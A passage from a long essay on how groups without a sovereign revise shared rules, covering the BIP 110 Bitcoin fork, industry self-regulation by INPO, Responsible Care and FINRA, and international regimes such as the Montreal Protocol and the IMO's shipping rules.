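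The first dispute was over a default setting. Every node chooses which unconfirmed payments to pass on, and nodes can differ about this without splitting the ledger. In October 2025, Bitcoin Core 30 raised the default limit on one kind of data field from 83 bytes to 100,000. Many objectors switched to Bitcoin Knots, a variant that kept the old limit, and it grew to 17.4 percent of the nodes that monitors could reach. Kumar found that pools with half the hash power were nonetheless mining the larger fields by May 2026, although 69 percent of nodes did not pass them on by default.

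Opponents of the data therefore tried to change the binding rules. In *BIP 110*, Ohm (2025) proposed a soft fork that would restrict most data fields to about 256 bytes for one year. Ohm's main argument was that a miner collects a single fee for including a file, while every node operator has to download and store it without payment. Ohm conceded that people could still cut files into pieces or disguise them as payments, and that in unlikely cases the new limits could freeze somebody's money.

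BIP 110 required 1,109 of 2,016 blocks, or 55 percent, to signal support. Ohm justified the low threshold by saying the change was urgent and temporary. If miners fell short, then from block 961,632 onwards nodes running the proposal would reject every block without the signal, similar to the threat in BIP 148. Knots released the software, and *ReducedData Temporary Softfork (BIP-110/RDTS)* asked Bitcoin Core to adopt it, but Core did not.

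Miners signalled support for BIP 110 in just under 2.5 percent of blocks in the last period before the deadline, according to Mark Erhardt, a BIP editor, in the developers' mailing list thread *BIP 110* (Atack, 2026). *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (b10c, 2026) recorded what happened after the deadline came on 8 August 2026. Miners found a version of block 961,632 without the signal at 19:36 UTC and a rival version with it at 20:12. The rival chain gained its second block at 21:49, when the main chain was already five blocks ahead. Three days later, the main chain led by more than 400 blocks.

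Greg Tonoski, a supporter, replied to Erhardt that BIP 110 had activated, citing an estimated 18,000 nodes. But nodes can only check blocks, and hardly anyone was producing blocks for these nodes to check.

The dissenters could not wait for mining to get easier, because the software adjusts the difficulty only once every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. Luke Dashjr, the maintainer of Knots, estimated that their chain had about 0.15 percent of the earlier hash power. At that rate, 2,016 blocks would take about 25 years. Dashjr's *Draft BIP* describes their solution, a hard fork to a mining method that existing machines cannot use. The fork also cut the expected number of guesses needed for the first new block by a factor of about four million. Dashjr still calls this chain Bitcoin and the other one "Spamcoin".

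### When a split settles a dispute

Bitcoin Cash gave people who wanted large blocks a currency that had them, and people who wanted small blocks no longer had to argue with their most determined opponents. The split worked because copying a ledger takes nothing away from those who keep the original. The lobster owners and the groundwater pumpers could not split off in this way because each group depended on a single shared stock.

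The founders of Bitcoin Cash had also prepared to operate separately from Bitcoin. They took a new name, made mining easier when there were too few miners, and blocked replays, in which someone copies a payment from one ledger to the other. Exchanges listed the coin separately. Even so, within months it traded at least 80 percent below bitcoin, and in November 2018 Bitcoin Cash split after another dispute over its rules.

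The supporters of BIP 110 had prepared to win rather than to run a separate chain. They kept the Bitcoin name, apparently had no replay protection, and had to invent a way to keep mining after their chain stalled. The split ended the dispute on the main chain within days, but only because so few miners joined them. If 40 percent of hash power had done so, businesses might have faced weeks in which neither chain was clearly going to survive.

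The possibility of splitting also protects the existing rule. People want the coin that others will accept, so each has reason to wait until many others switch, as with IPv4. Defenders of the old rule start with the name, the exchanges and most of the software, and they can resist a hard fork by not upgrading. Soft forks reduce that advantage because old nodes accept blocks that follow the new rules, but BIP 110 was a soft fork and still failed because too few miners supported it.

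### Whether developers or pools govern

The concentration of Bitcoin mining is a reason to doubt that the system lacks a ruler. In the figures that Foytik and colleagues used, the three largest pools had about 63 percent of hash power. Kumar's study of default settings shows that pools can decide for themselves when to adopt a change. Pools with half the hash power began accepting lower fees 43 days before any Core release allowed them by default, because doing so only required changing a setting and brought in extra money. They took between 8 and 20 months to support new Core rules that protect users of Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin. Those rules required new software and earned pools almost nothing.

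However, each pool may choose those settings for itself, and miners can leave a pool whose choices they dislike. By contrast, support from 83 percent of hash power was not enough to change the binding rules to allow 2 MB blocks.

Core developers seem to have more influence over the binding rules. Bitcoin XT, Bitcoin Classic, SegWit2x and BIP 110 all went ahead without Core's support, and all failed. BIP 148 also went ahead without Core's support, but it aimed to activate something Core had written. Core therefore seems to have something close to a veto, but it can't force others to adopt its changes. After it released SegWit, it could not get miners to signal for it for eight months.

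Some developers worry about appearing to have more authority than they do. After the August split, developers and BIP editors debated in *BIP 110* (jonatack, 2026) which procedure allowed them to mark the proposal as closed. Gregory Maxwell, a longtime Bitcoin developer, wrote that the "BIPs repo is emphatically not the governance of bitcoin", and warned that the editors will gain authority if people believe they have it. The editors closed the proposal on 10 August without following the usual sequence.

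Exchanges may matter more than developers or pools. Foytik and colleagues ran 1,330 simulations of disputed soft forks, using real Bitcoin software and simulated decisions by miners, exchanges and users. They concluded that an upgrade could not win with less than about 45 to 50 percent of economic weight, measured mainly by the coins each participant held, and always won with more than about 80 percent. Between those levels, the result depended on which side the largest pools had committed to. Nodes run by individual users had no detectable effect.

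The researchers gave four large exchanges about two thirds of all economic weight and let economic support determine half of each coin's price, so the importance of exchanges in the results follows partly from these assumptions. Still, the result fits what happened to the supporters of BIP 110, who had thousands of nodes but very little other support.

Developers, pools and exchanges can each do a lot to stop a change, but none of them can impose one alone. Miners came closest with BIP 91, when most of them threatened to reject the others' blocks, but even that depended on nodes and exchanges accepting the result. No government ordered or enforced any of these changes. With no sovereign to pick a block size in 2015, Bitcoin's users argued for two years and ended up with two currencies.

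## Industry self-regulation: nuclear operators, chemical makers and stockbrokers

Nuclear operators cannot separate themselves from their rivals as easily as Bitcoin's dissenters, who could leave with a full copy of the ledger, because an accident at any plant may turn the public and the government against every operator. Companies that share a reputation sometimes set up a joint body to regulate themselves. Three American examples are the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers and is the model for plans for an AI industry body.

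### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but share prices fell across the electric utility industry. Before the end of the year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman concluded, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008).

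In *Why is INPO far more effective*, the blogger Devanney argues that shared liability drove nuclear operators to regulate themselves, because federal law makes every reactor owner help pay for an accident at any plant. But in 1979 the law capped that payment at $5 million per reactor, a small sum compared with the price of a plant, so fear of the public and of new regulation seems a more likely motive.

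INPO now has 22 members, including every company with a licence to operate or build a commercial reactor in the United States. Members' dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million a year, and their chief executives fill most of its board. It does not lobby for nuclear power, because that could make its judgements look less objective. These details come from INPO's own chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a report by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

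The NRC inspects plants for compliance with federal rules. INPO sets standards that often go further, on matters from maintenance to leadership. Its staff write them with help from plant experts, and its chief executive issues the most important ones. The decision rule is "INPO decides," according to a 2011 presentation published by the think tank CSIS.

No government agency has to approve a change, so INPO can act fairly fast. In 2016, for example, it noticed that mistakes by reactor operators were becoming more common. It issued mandatory recommendations in 2017, made more than 20 plant visits in 2017 and 2018, and credits these steps with reversing the trend. Broader revisions take longer. An industry advisory group helped write INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2004, and INPO replaced them in 2012 with a version developed with the NRC and an international association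 of nuclear operators.

An INPO team visits each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review by 18 to 25 people and a smaller visit. The teams include employees of other utilities, who watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies. The plant then gets an overall score from 1, the best, to 5. INPO expected its members to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, and those people also take home what they learn. Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, output and incidents, which companies can use to compare their plants with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

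INPO keeps the scores from the public, partly so that plant staff will speak frankly to its teams. But chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at a closed session every year, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes. INPO also sends its reports to the insurer that the utilities jointly own, and a bad result can raise a member's premiums.

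If a member still does not respond, INPO can go to the member's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership. Leaving is legal, but no operator has done it. Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. A departing company would also need another way to show the NRC that its staff are properly trained, since the NRC accepts accreditation by a board that works with INPO.

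### Warnings at Peach Bottom

For several years this pressure failed at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a letter to the company's board, and the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant its worst score, a 5, and Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The score improved to 4 in late 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. INPO inspected again in September and gave it another 5. When INPO's team presented further problems in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

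Austin resigned in February 1988, after INPO's criticism became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The company also had to pay a fine that the NRC (1988) called its largest ever for a utility.

INPO had therefore spotted serious trouble more than two years before the shutdown but could not make the company fix it. Its warnings do carry more weight because the NRC exists. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the company has not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by 2000 INPO had also twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant.

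### INPO's effect on safety

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first detailed study of INPO, judged it a surprising success. Rees credited much of this to a sense of shared duty among the people who run the plants. But King and Lenox note that Rees also described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish companies if persuasion failed.

American plants have improved. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88 percent by 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns, called scrams, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to well under one. INPO reports that radiation doses and workplace accidents are near record lows. However, scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years, and INPO says the industry is struggling to halve the number of serious failures from its 2021 level.

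It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and stationed more inspectors at plants. Many reactors were new in 1980 and had early faults that their owners later fixed. Some of the worst performers closed. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to avoid shutdowns. Because every operator belongs to INPO, researchers also have no non-members to compare them with.

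The better evidence comes from cases in which INPO targeted one problem and that problem then shrank, as with the operators' mistakes in 2016. Even in these cases, INPO may not have caused the improvement, because an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one anyway.

INPO has also missed serious dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant for years without discovering the damage. INPO responded quickly after the near miss, starting special visits in 2003 to look for such leaks.

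### Chemical makers without inspectors

The chemical industry faced a similar loss of trust after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

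Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no pollution limits. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company might have complied by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study in 2000.

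King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They followed 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Only 130 of these companies were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the factories.

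The researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, based on the size of spill that requires a company to take emergency action. That threshold is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory with a given number of employees would normally emit, separately for each branch of the industry and each year. A factory's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, in standardised units. They averaged these scores for each company, giving larger factories more weight, and counted a fall in the average from one year to the next as an improvement.

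Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier companies had more to gain from joining, because membership made them look like everyone else and protected them from criticism. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than comparable companies, by 0.045 units a year. The standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.4.

Non-members' yearly rate of reduction in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points between the late 1980s and the years after 1990, while members' rose by about 2.

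These results suggest that the programme did little to reduce its members' emissions, but they are weaker evidence that it made them worse. The difference in yearly improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox thought the programme might have helped by drawing attention to companies that had not joined.

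Later research found different effects on pollution and accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

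In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched similar plants instead, the estimate fell to 0.66. *Irresponsible Care*, a report by the campaign group PIRG, counted 25,188 accidents at members' sites from 1990 to 2003 and found no decline, but it did not compare members with other companies.

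The results for pollution and accidents could both be right. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant and make national news, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Members therefore had more reason to follow the safety parts of the code even if nobody checked.

### Adding outside auditors

Criticism of Responsible Care led the industry to tighten its rules. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that by October 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme that required outside verification. From 2005, members had to get outside certification for their participation in Responsible Care. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from King's business school, the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credited the King and Lenox research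 with a direct role in the reform.

Certification does not seem to have reduced emissions or accidents much. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Neither result rules out a small benefit. One likely reason for the weak results is that auditors certify how a company manages safety and pollution but do not require any particular level of either.

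The trade association is now called the American Chemistry Council, and outsiders audit nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' hazardous air pollutants had risen 2 percent since 2017, although more facilities were reporting them. The 2025 edition reported a fall of 6 percent since 2017. Neither figure shows whether the programme works, because the industry might have changed as much without it.

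### Stockbrokers and the Securities and Exchange Commission

Brokers have much less choice about self-regulation. Federal law requires almost every firm that buys and sells securities for the public to join FINRA, a private non-profit organisation with more than 3,000 member firms. An exemption covers some firms that trade only on exchanges they already belong to. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, narrowed this exemption in 2023, and FINRA then created a shorter application and a partial fee waiver for the firms that now had to join (SEC, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2023).

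Anyone can suggest a new FINRA rule, including firms, investors and the SEC. According to FINRA, its staff then normally draft the rule and estimate its economic effects, and committees of large and small firms comment before it goes to the board. The board may publish the draft for one or two months of public comment or send it straight to the SEC.

The SEC then publishes the rule and usually allows another 21 days for comment. Its staff check whether the rule is consistent with federal securities law and may ask for changes. The SEC generally has up to 240 days to approve or reject the rule. If the SEC approves it, FINRA announces when it will take effect. Minor rule changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

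A recent change let brokers supervise colleagues from home without FINRA treating the home as a branch office, which means fewer inspections. FINRA first filed the proposal in July 2022 and replaced it with a revised version in March 2023. The SEC opened formal proceedings on that version before approving it in November 2023. The rule took effect in June 2024, 23 months after the first filing.

Another change let FINRA make firms with unusually bad records set money aside in a restricted account. It took 32 months, from FINRA's first request for comments in May 2019 until January 2022. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, complained that the proposal still did not ensure that customers would get the money firms owed them.

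FINRA examines its members and can fine or suspend them, bar individuals from the industry and expel firms. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. Expulsion is the harshest penalty because a firm outside FINRA generally cannot do securities business with the public.

The state limits even that power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the case. In June 2025 FINRA changed its rules to put certain expulsions on hold, and the change took effect on filing (SEC 2025). FINRA shows that a private body can regularly revise its rules and enforce them, but FINRA does so with powers that come from the state.

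### Why membership matters more in some industries

The six questions used for Monhegan's lobster fleet give quite different answers here.

| Question | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change? | Mainly INPO's staff, with members' experts | The trade association and its members | Anyone, including the SEC |
| How much agreement does it need? | INPO decides after consulting members | Members ratified the programme in 1989 | FINRA's board and then the SEC approve most rules |
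| What happens to those who refuse? | Pressure from other chief executives, then possible suspension | Possible loss of membership | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Who checks compliance? | INPO's staff and rivals' employees | The companies themselves, with outside auditors since 2005 | FINRA's examiners |
| Who punishes? | INPO and the insurer, with the NRC for breaches of law | The trade association | FINRA, subject to review |
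| What state backing exists? | The NRC can shut a plant | Environmental law applies, but nothing compels membership | Federal law compels most firms to join |

A shared reputation gave both the nuclear and the chemical companies a reason to organise, but it gives each member less reason to obey when the group is large. If an accident would lower the combined value of the other companies in an industry by $440 million, and there were 22 of them of equal size, each would lose about $20 million and so have reason to spend some money stopping a careless rival. If there were 160, each would lose less than $3 million and might prefer to leave the job to someone else.

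A code can also repair an industry's reputation without improving its conduct. Barnett and King found that accidents at one chemical company did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry created Responsible Care. This also removed some of the public pressure that had made the companies adopt the code.

Inspection seems to need a clear standard and a consequence. INPO's teams score a plant against detailed criteria, and the plant's rivals and insurer see the result. Responsible Care's auditors came from outside, which should have made them more independent than INPO's borrowed engineers. But the two studies of certification found no clear benefit, so hiring independent inspectors isn't enough.

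The force of a threat to expel a company depends on what the company would lose. An expelled chemical company can keep selling chemicals, and Nash notes that companies outside a trade association still get many of the benefits of its lobbying. An expelled broker loses most of its business, and a nuclear operator that leaves INPO might lose its insurance. Because brokers and reactor owners would lose so much each year from exclusion, the compliance condition from game theory implies that they will keep rules that demand a larger sacrifice.

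These explanations are hard to separate from state backing, because INPO and FINRA both have strong inspections, costly exclusion and a powerful regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the presidential commission on the disaster suggested that oil companies create a body like INPO, an idea that Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* took seriously. But the commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) concluded that the industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight. The commission also thought oversight alone could not reduce them as far as possible.

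The nuclear case suggests why both an industry body and a state regulator might be useful. INPO noticed the decline at Peach Bottom early and could tell its managers exactly what was wrong, while the NRC had the power to shut down the reactors. INPO also changed its rules without waiting for the NRC to write them. A state may therefore be needed to deal with stubborn members even where it is not best placed to write the rules.

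### Protecting incumbents

Self-regulatory bodies may also serve their members in ways that harm outsiders. Adam Smith warned in 1776 that when people in the same trade meet, the conversation tends to end in a plan to raise prices. Existing companies might write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow and call them safety measures. An audit that costs $100,000 a year would take 2 percent of revenue at a company with $5 million in annual sales, but 0.01 percent at one with $1 billion.

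American stockbrokers are the clearest example of effective private enforcement that upheld a cartel. For most of the period from 1792 to 1975, members of the New York Stock Exchange, a self-regulatory body, agreed not to charge customers less than a fixed commission, and they punished members who did. The SEC ended fixed commissions on 1 May 1975, and large investors soon paid much less.

The evidence about FINRA is less clear. Its membership has fallen from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to fewer than 3,500, and small firms often complain about the burden of its rules. But mergers, cheap online trading and the 2008 financial crisis would have reduced the number of firms anyway. FINRA's by-laws require more public than industry representatives on its board, and federal law forbids rules that restrict competition unnecessarily. When the SEC made more trading firms join, FINRA proposed to exempt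 their trades from one of its fees, which it would be unlikely to do if its main aim were to keep newcomers out.

Companies could sell chemicals without joining Responsible Care, so it did not keep competitors out of the market. Any protection it gave was against critics and regulators. King and Lenox thought the code could act as a "smoke screen" that made clean and dirty companies look alike. If so, it harmed both cleaner companies, which could no longer stand out, and people living near the dirtier plants.

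INPO has had little chance to exclude anybody, because the NRC's licensing process is a far higher barrier to new nuclear operators. INPO has been trying to recruit newcomers since 2023, and the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports one early success. TerraPower is developing a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, unlike the water-cooled plants that INPO's members run. If INPO has to decide which of the standards written for those plants should apply to TerraPower, that will be a harder test, because TerraPower's future competitors hold most of the seats on INPO's board.

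## International regimes: the ozone treaty, shipping rules and bank capital standards

INPO and FINRA can turn to a federal regulator when a member will not comply. Governments have no regulator above them, and under ordinary treaty law an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Getting each state's acceptance can take decades, so governments have looked for faster ways to revise their shared rules on ozone, shipping and banking.

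### Two ways to change the ozone treaty

In the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments agreed to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but the chemicals damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The science was changing quickly, so the negotiators included two procedures for revising the treaty. The parties can use an adjustment to change how much of a listed chemical countries may produce or consume, and by when. They need an amendment for most other changes, such as adding a chemical to the list.

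The treaty's secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the parties meet. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote. Under the current text on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's website, an adjustment then needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. If 100 developing countries and 40 others voted, it would need 94 votes, with at least 51 from the developing countries and 21 from the others.

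An adjustment binds all parties, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. A government cannot opt out of an adjustment, although it can leave the treaty with a year's notice. But an adjustment for a chemical added by a later amendment binds only the states that have ratified that amendment.

The two thirds originally had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, according to an older text published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. That requirement gave the United States and the European Community extra weight. Developing countries won the present rule in 1990 through an amendment, which is the slow procedure, so the parties have already used it to change how they vote under the fast procedure.

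The parties to the ozone treaty have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. In 1987 they had promised only to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Some changes were much smaller. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the official ozone-depletion rating of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6 on a scale where a common CFC counts as 1.

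The parties have never had to vote on an adjustment, but the possibility of a vote leaves a lone objector with much less bargaining power. The procedure can also be quick. In March 2007 several countries proposed phasing out HCFCs, less harmful substitutes for CFCs, earlier than planned. The parties agreed that September to move the phase-out forward by about ten years, and the adjustment took effect in May 2008.

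Amendments take longer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another group of substitutes, warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer, and they were not on the treaty's list. In 2009, countries began proposing to add them. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and the first cuts were due in 2019, nearly ten years after the first proposal.

Even then, the amendment bound only the states that had ratified it. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) put the number at 169 in November 2025. A year later, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). The 22 that had not included Algeria and Libya.

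World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Some of that fall would probably have happened without the amendment. The European Union was already restricting HFCs before the amendment was adopted in 2016, and the United States passed its own HFC law in 2020, two years before it ratified the amendment.

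### Trade limits and a fund

Parties may not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, unless an outsider shows that it keeps to the same limits. This ban corresponds to exclusion in the compliance condition from game theory. A country outside the treaty loses more suppliers and customers as others join. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the threat of a ban was a main reason nearly every country joined, even though parties rarely had to carry it out. But for HFCs the ban begins only in 2033, so the 22 countries outside the Kigali Amendment can stay out for several years before they lose any trade.

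Developing countries also wanted money, and China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The seven lobster owners who gained from an earlier closing date could have paid the other three to agree in the same way.

The fund's money may now be getting scarcer. Its technical advisers estimated that it needed $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported. That is 57 percent of the lower estimate. A developing country that ratified expecting help might fall behind on its cuts or ask for more time.

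Each government reports its own figures, but atmospheric measurements provide a check that most regimes lack. In 2018 scientists at monitoring stations found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply.

### How much the ozone treaty owed to the United States

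American officials were among the strongest supporters of the 1987 treaty. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that its benefits to the United States, mostly from preventing skin cancer, would be worth about 170 times its cost, and that the country would gain even if no other country made cuts. The United States therefore never faced the lobster owner's temptation to leave the sacrifice to others. It was a powerful state that wanted the rule for its own benefit, and it did much of the persuading, much as Kindleberger's stabiliser would.

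The treaty has faced milder American opposition a few times. In 1990 the White House objected to the new fund but backed down within weeks under pressure from allies and American industry. In 2003 the United States asked for large exemptions from the ban on methyl bromide, which its strawberry and tomato growers used. The other parties resisted at first, but at a special meeting in March 2004 they agreed that in 2005 it could use more than a third as much as it had in 1991. The ban survived, and American exemptions shrank over the next decade, but a small country might not have received such generous terms.

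The Kigali Amendment took effect during the first Trump administration, which declined to send it to the Senate. This shows that the parties could proceed without the United States, but it doesn't show that they could have overcome a determined American effort to stop them.

### Silence counts as consent at sea

Ratification had caused even more trouble at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Under its 1960 safety treaty, known as SOLAS, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it, so governments could block a change by doing nothing. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

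In the 1970s governments reversed the default with tacit acceptance, under which an adopted amendment binds each party unless enough parties object by a set date. The thresholds below apply to most of the technical annexes of the 1974 version of SOLAS, and to those of MARPOL, the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973).

| | SOLAS | MARPOL |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to adopt | Two thirds of the parties voting | Two thirds of the parties voting |
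| Time allowed for objections | Normally two years, and at least one | At least ten months |
| Objections that stop the change | More than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage | At least a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage |
| Entry into force | Six months after acceptance | Six months after acceptance |

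A MARPOL amendment can therefore take effect 16 months after adoption, as the rule requiring ships to report their fuel use did. Governments adopted that rule in October 2016, and the IMO resolution set a deadline of 1 September 2017 for objections. Too few governments objected to block it, so it took effect on 1 March 2018. Changes to MARPOL's main articles, unlike changes to its annexes, still need two thirds of the parties to accept them expressly.

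A state that dislikes a MARPOL amendment can opt out by objecting before it takes effect, so tacit acceptance binds states less strictly than an ozone adjustment does. The IMO cannot enforce its treaties, so the country where a ship is registered is mainly responsible for punishing violations. But opting out may do little for a state's shipowners, because their ships still have to visit other countries' ports, where inspectors can hold a ship that falls short. MARPOL parties have also agreed not to treat ships from countries outside the treaty more favourably than their own.

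The reporting rule required little of anybody, so it is weak evidence that the procedure can deliver hard changes. The limit on sulphur in ships' fuel is better evidence. In 2008 governments agreed to cut the maximum outside specially protected seas from 4.5 percent to 0.5 percent, in steps ending in 2020, and too few states objected to block the change. Low-sulphur fuel cost more, so shipowners had little reason to buy it without a rule. In 2018 the first Trump administration backed a softer start to the final step, but other governments did not agree, and the limit took effect on schedule on 1 January 2020. Most ships switched fuel, while some fitted equipment to clean their exhaust.

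### The Net-Zero Framework

Tacit acceptance helps only after governments have adopted a change. The IMO's plan for greenhouse gases has been stuck at adoption since October 2025.

The draft Net-Zero Framework would add two targets to MARPOL for the greenhouse gases that a large ship's fuel emits per unit of energy. A ship that missed either target would have to pay. The 2028 targets were 4 and 17 percent below a reference level. A ship that burned ordinary fuel at the reference level and emitted 10,000 tonnes that year would miss the easier target by 400 tonnes and pay $380 for each of them. It would also pay $100 a tonne for the 1,300 tonnes between the two targets, for a total of $282,000. The money would go to a fund that rewards cleaner fuels and helps developing countries.

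In April 2025, 63 states, including the EU's members, China, India and Japan, voted to approve the draft, as gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* reports. Sixteen voted against. The United States had walked out of the talks that week and warned of "reciprocal measures". By October it was considering port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions against governments that supported the plan, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025).

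On 15 October, during the meeting that was due to adopt the framework, the United States also proposed that the framework should need explicit rather than tacit acceptance (Wittels, 2025, *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*). This would have made the framework much harder to bring into force. Suppose a treaty has 108 parties, of which 60 accept an amendment, 20 object and 28 do nothing. Under tacit acceptance, the amendment passes if the objectors own less than half of the world's tonnage, because blocking it by number takes 36 objections. It fails under explicit acceptance, which requires 72 parties to accept.

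The meeting adjourned before holding that vote. On 17 October Brazil asked for a decision on the framework itself, and Saudi Arabia then called for a vote on adjourning for a year. The IMO's lawyers advised that procedural motions come first, according to the campaign group Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List reported that the adjournment passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China voted for the delay, and Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that Japan and Greece abstained.

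Adjourning needed only a simple majority, whereas adopting the framework needed two thirds. Supporters might have lost a direct vote too, because even if all 63 states that approved the draft in April had voted for it again, 32 votes against would have defeated it. Some of the 57 states that voted to adjourn did not oppose the framework and may only have wanted more time, so the vote does not measure how many states had turned against it. But several governments did move away from their April positions after months of American threats, which probably contributed to at least some of those changes.

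### Another year without a vote

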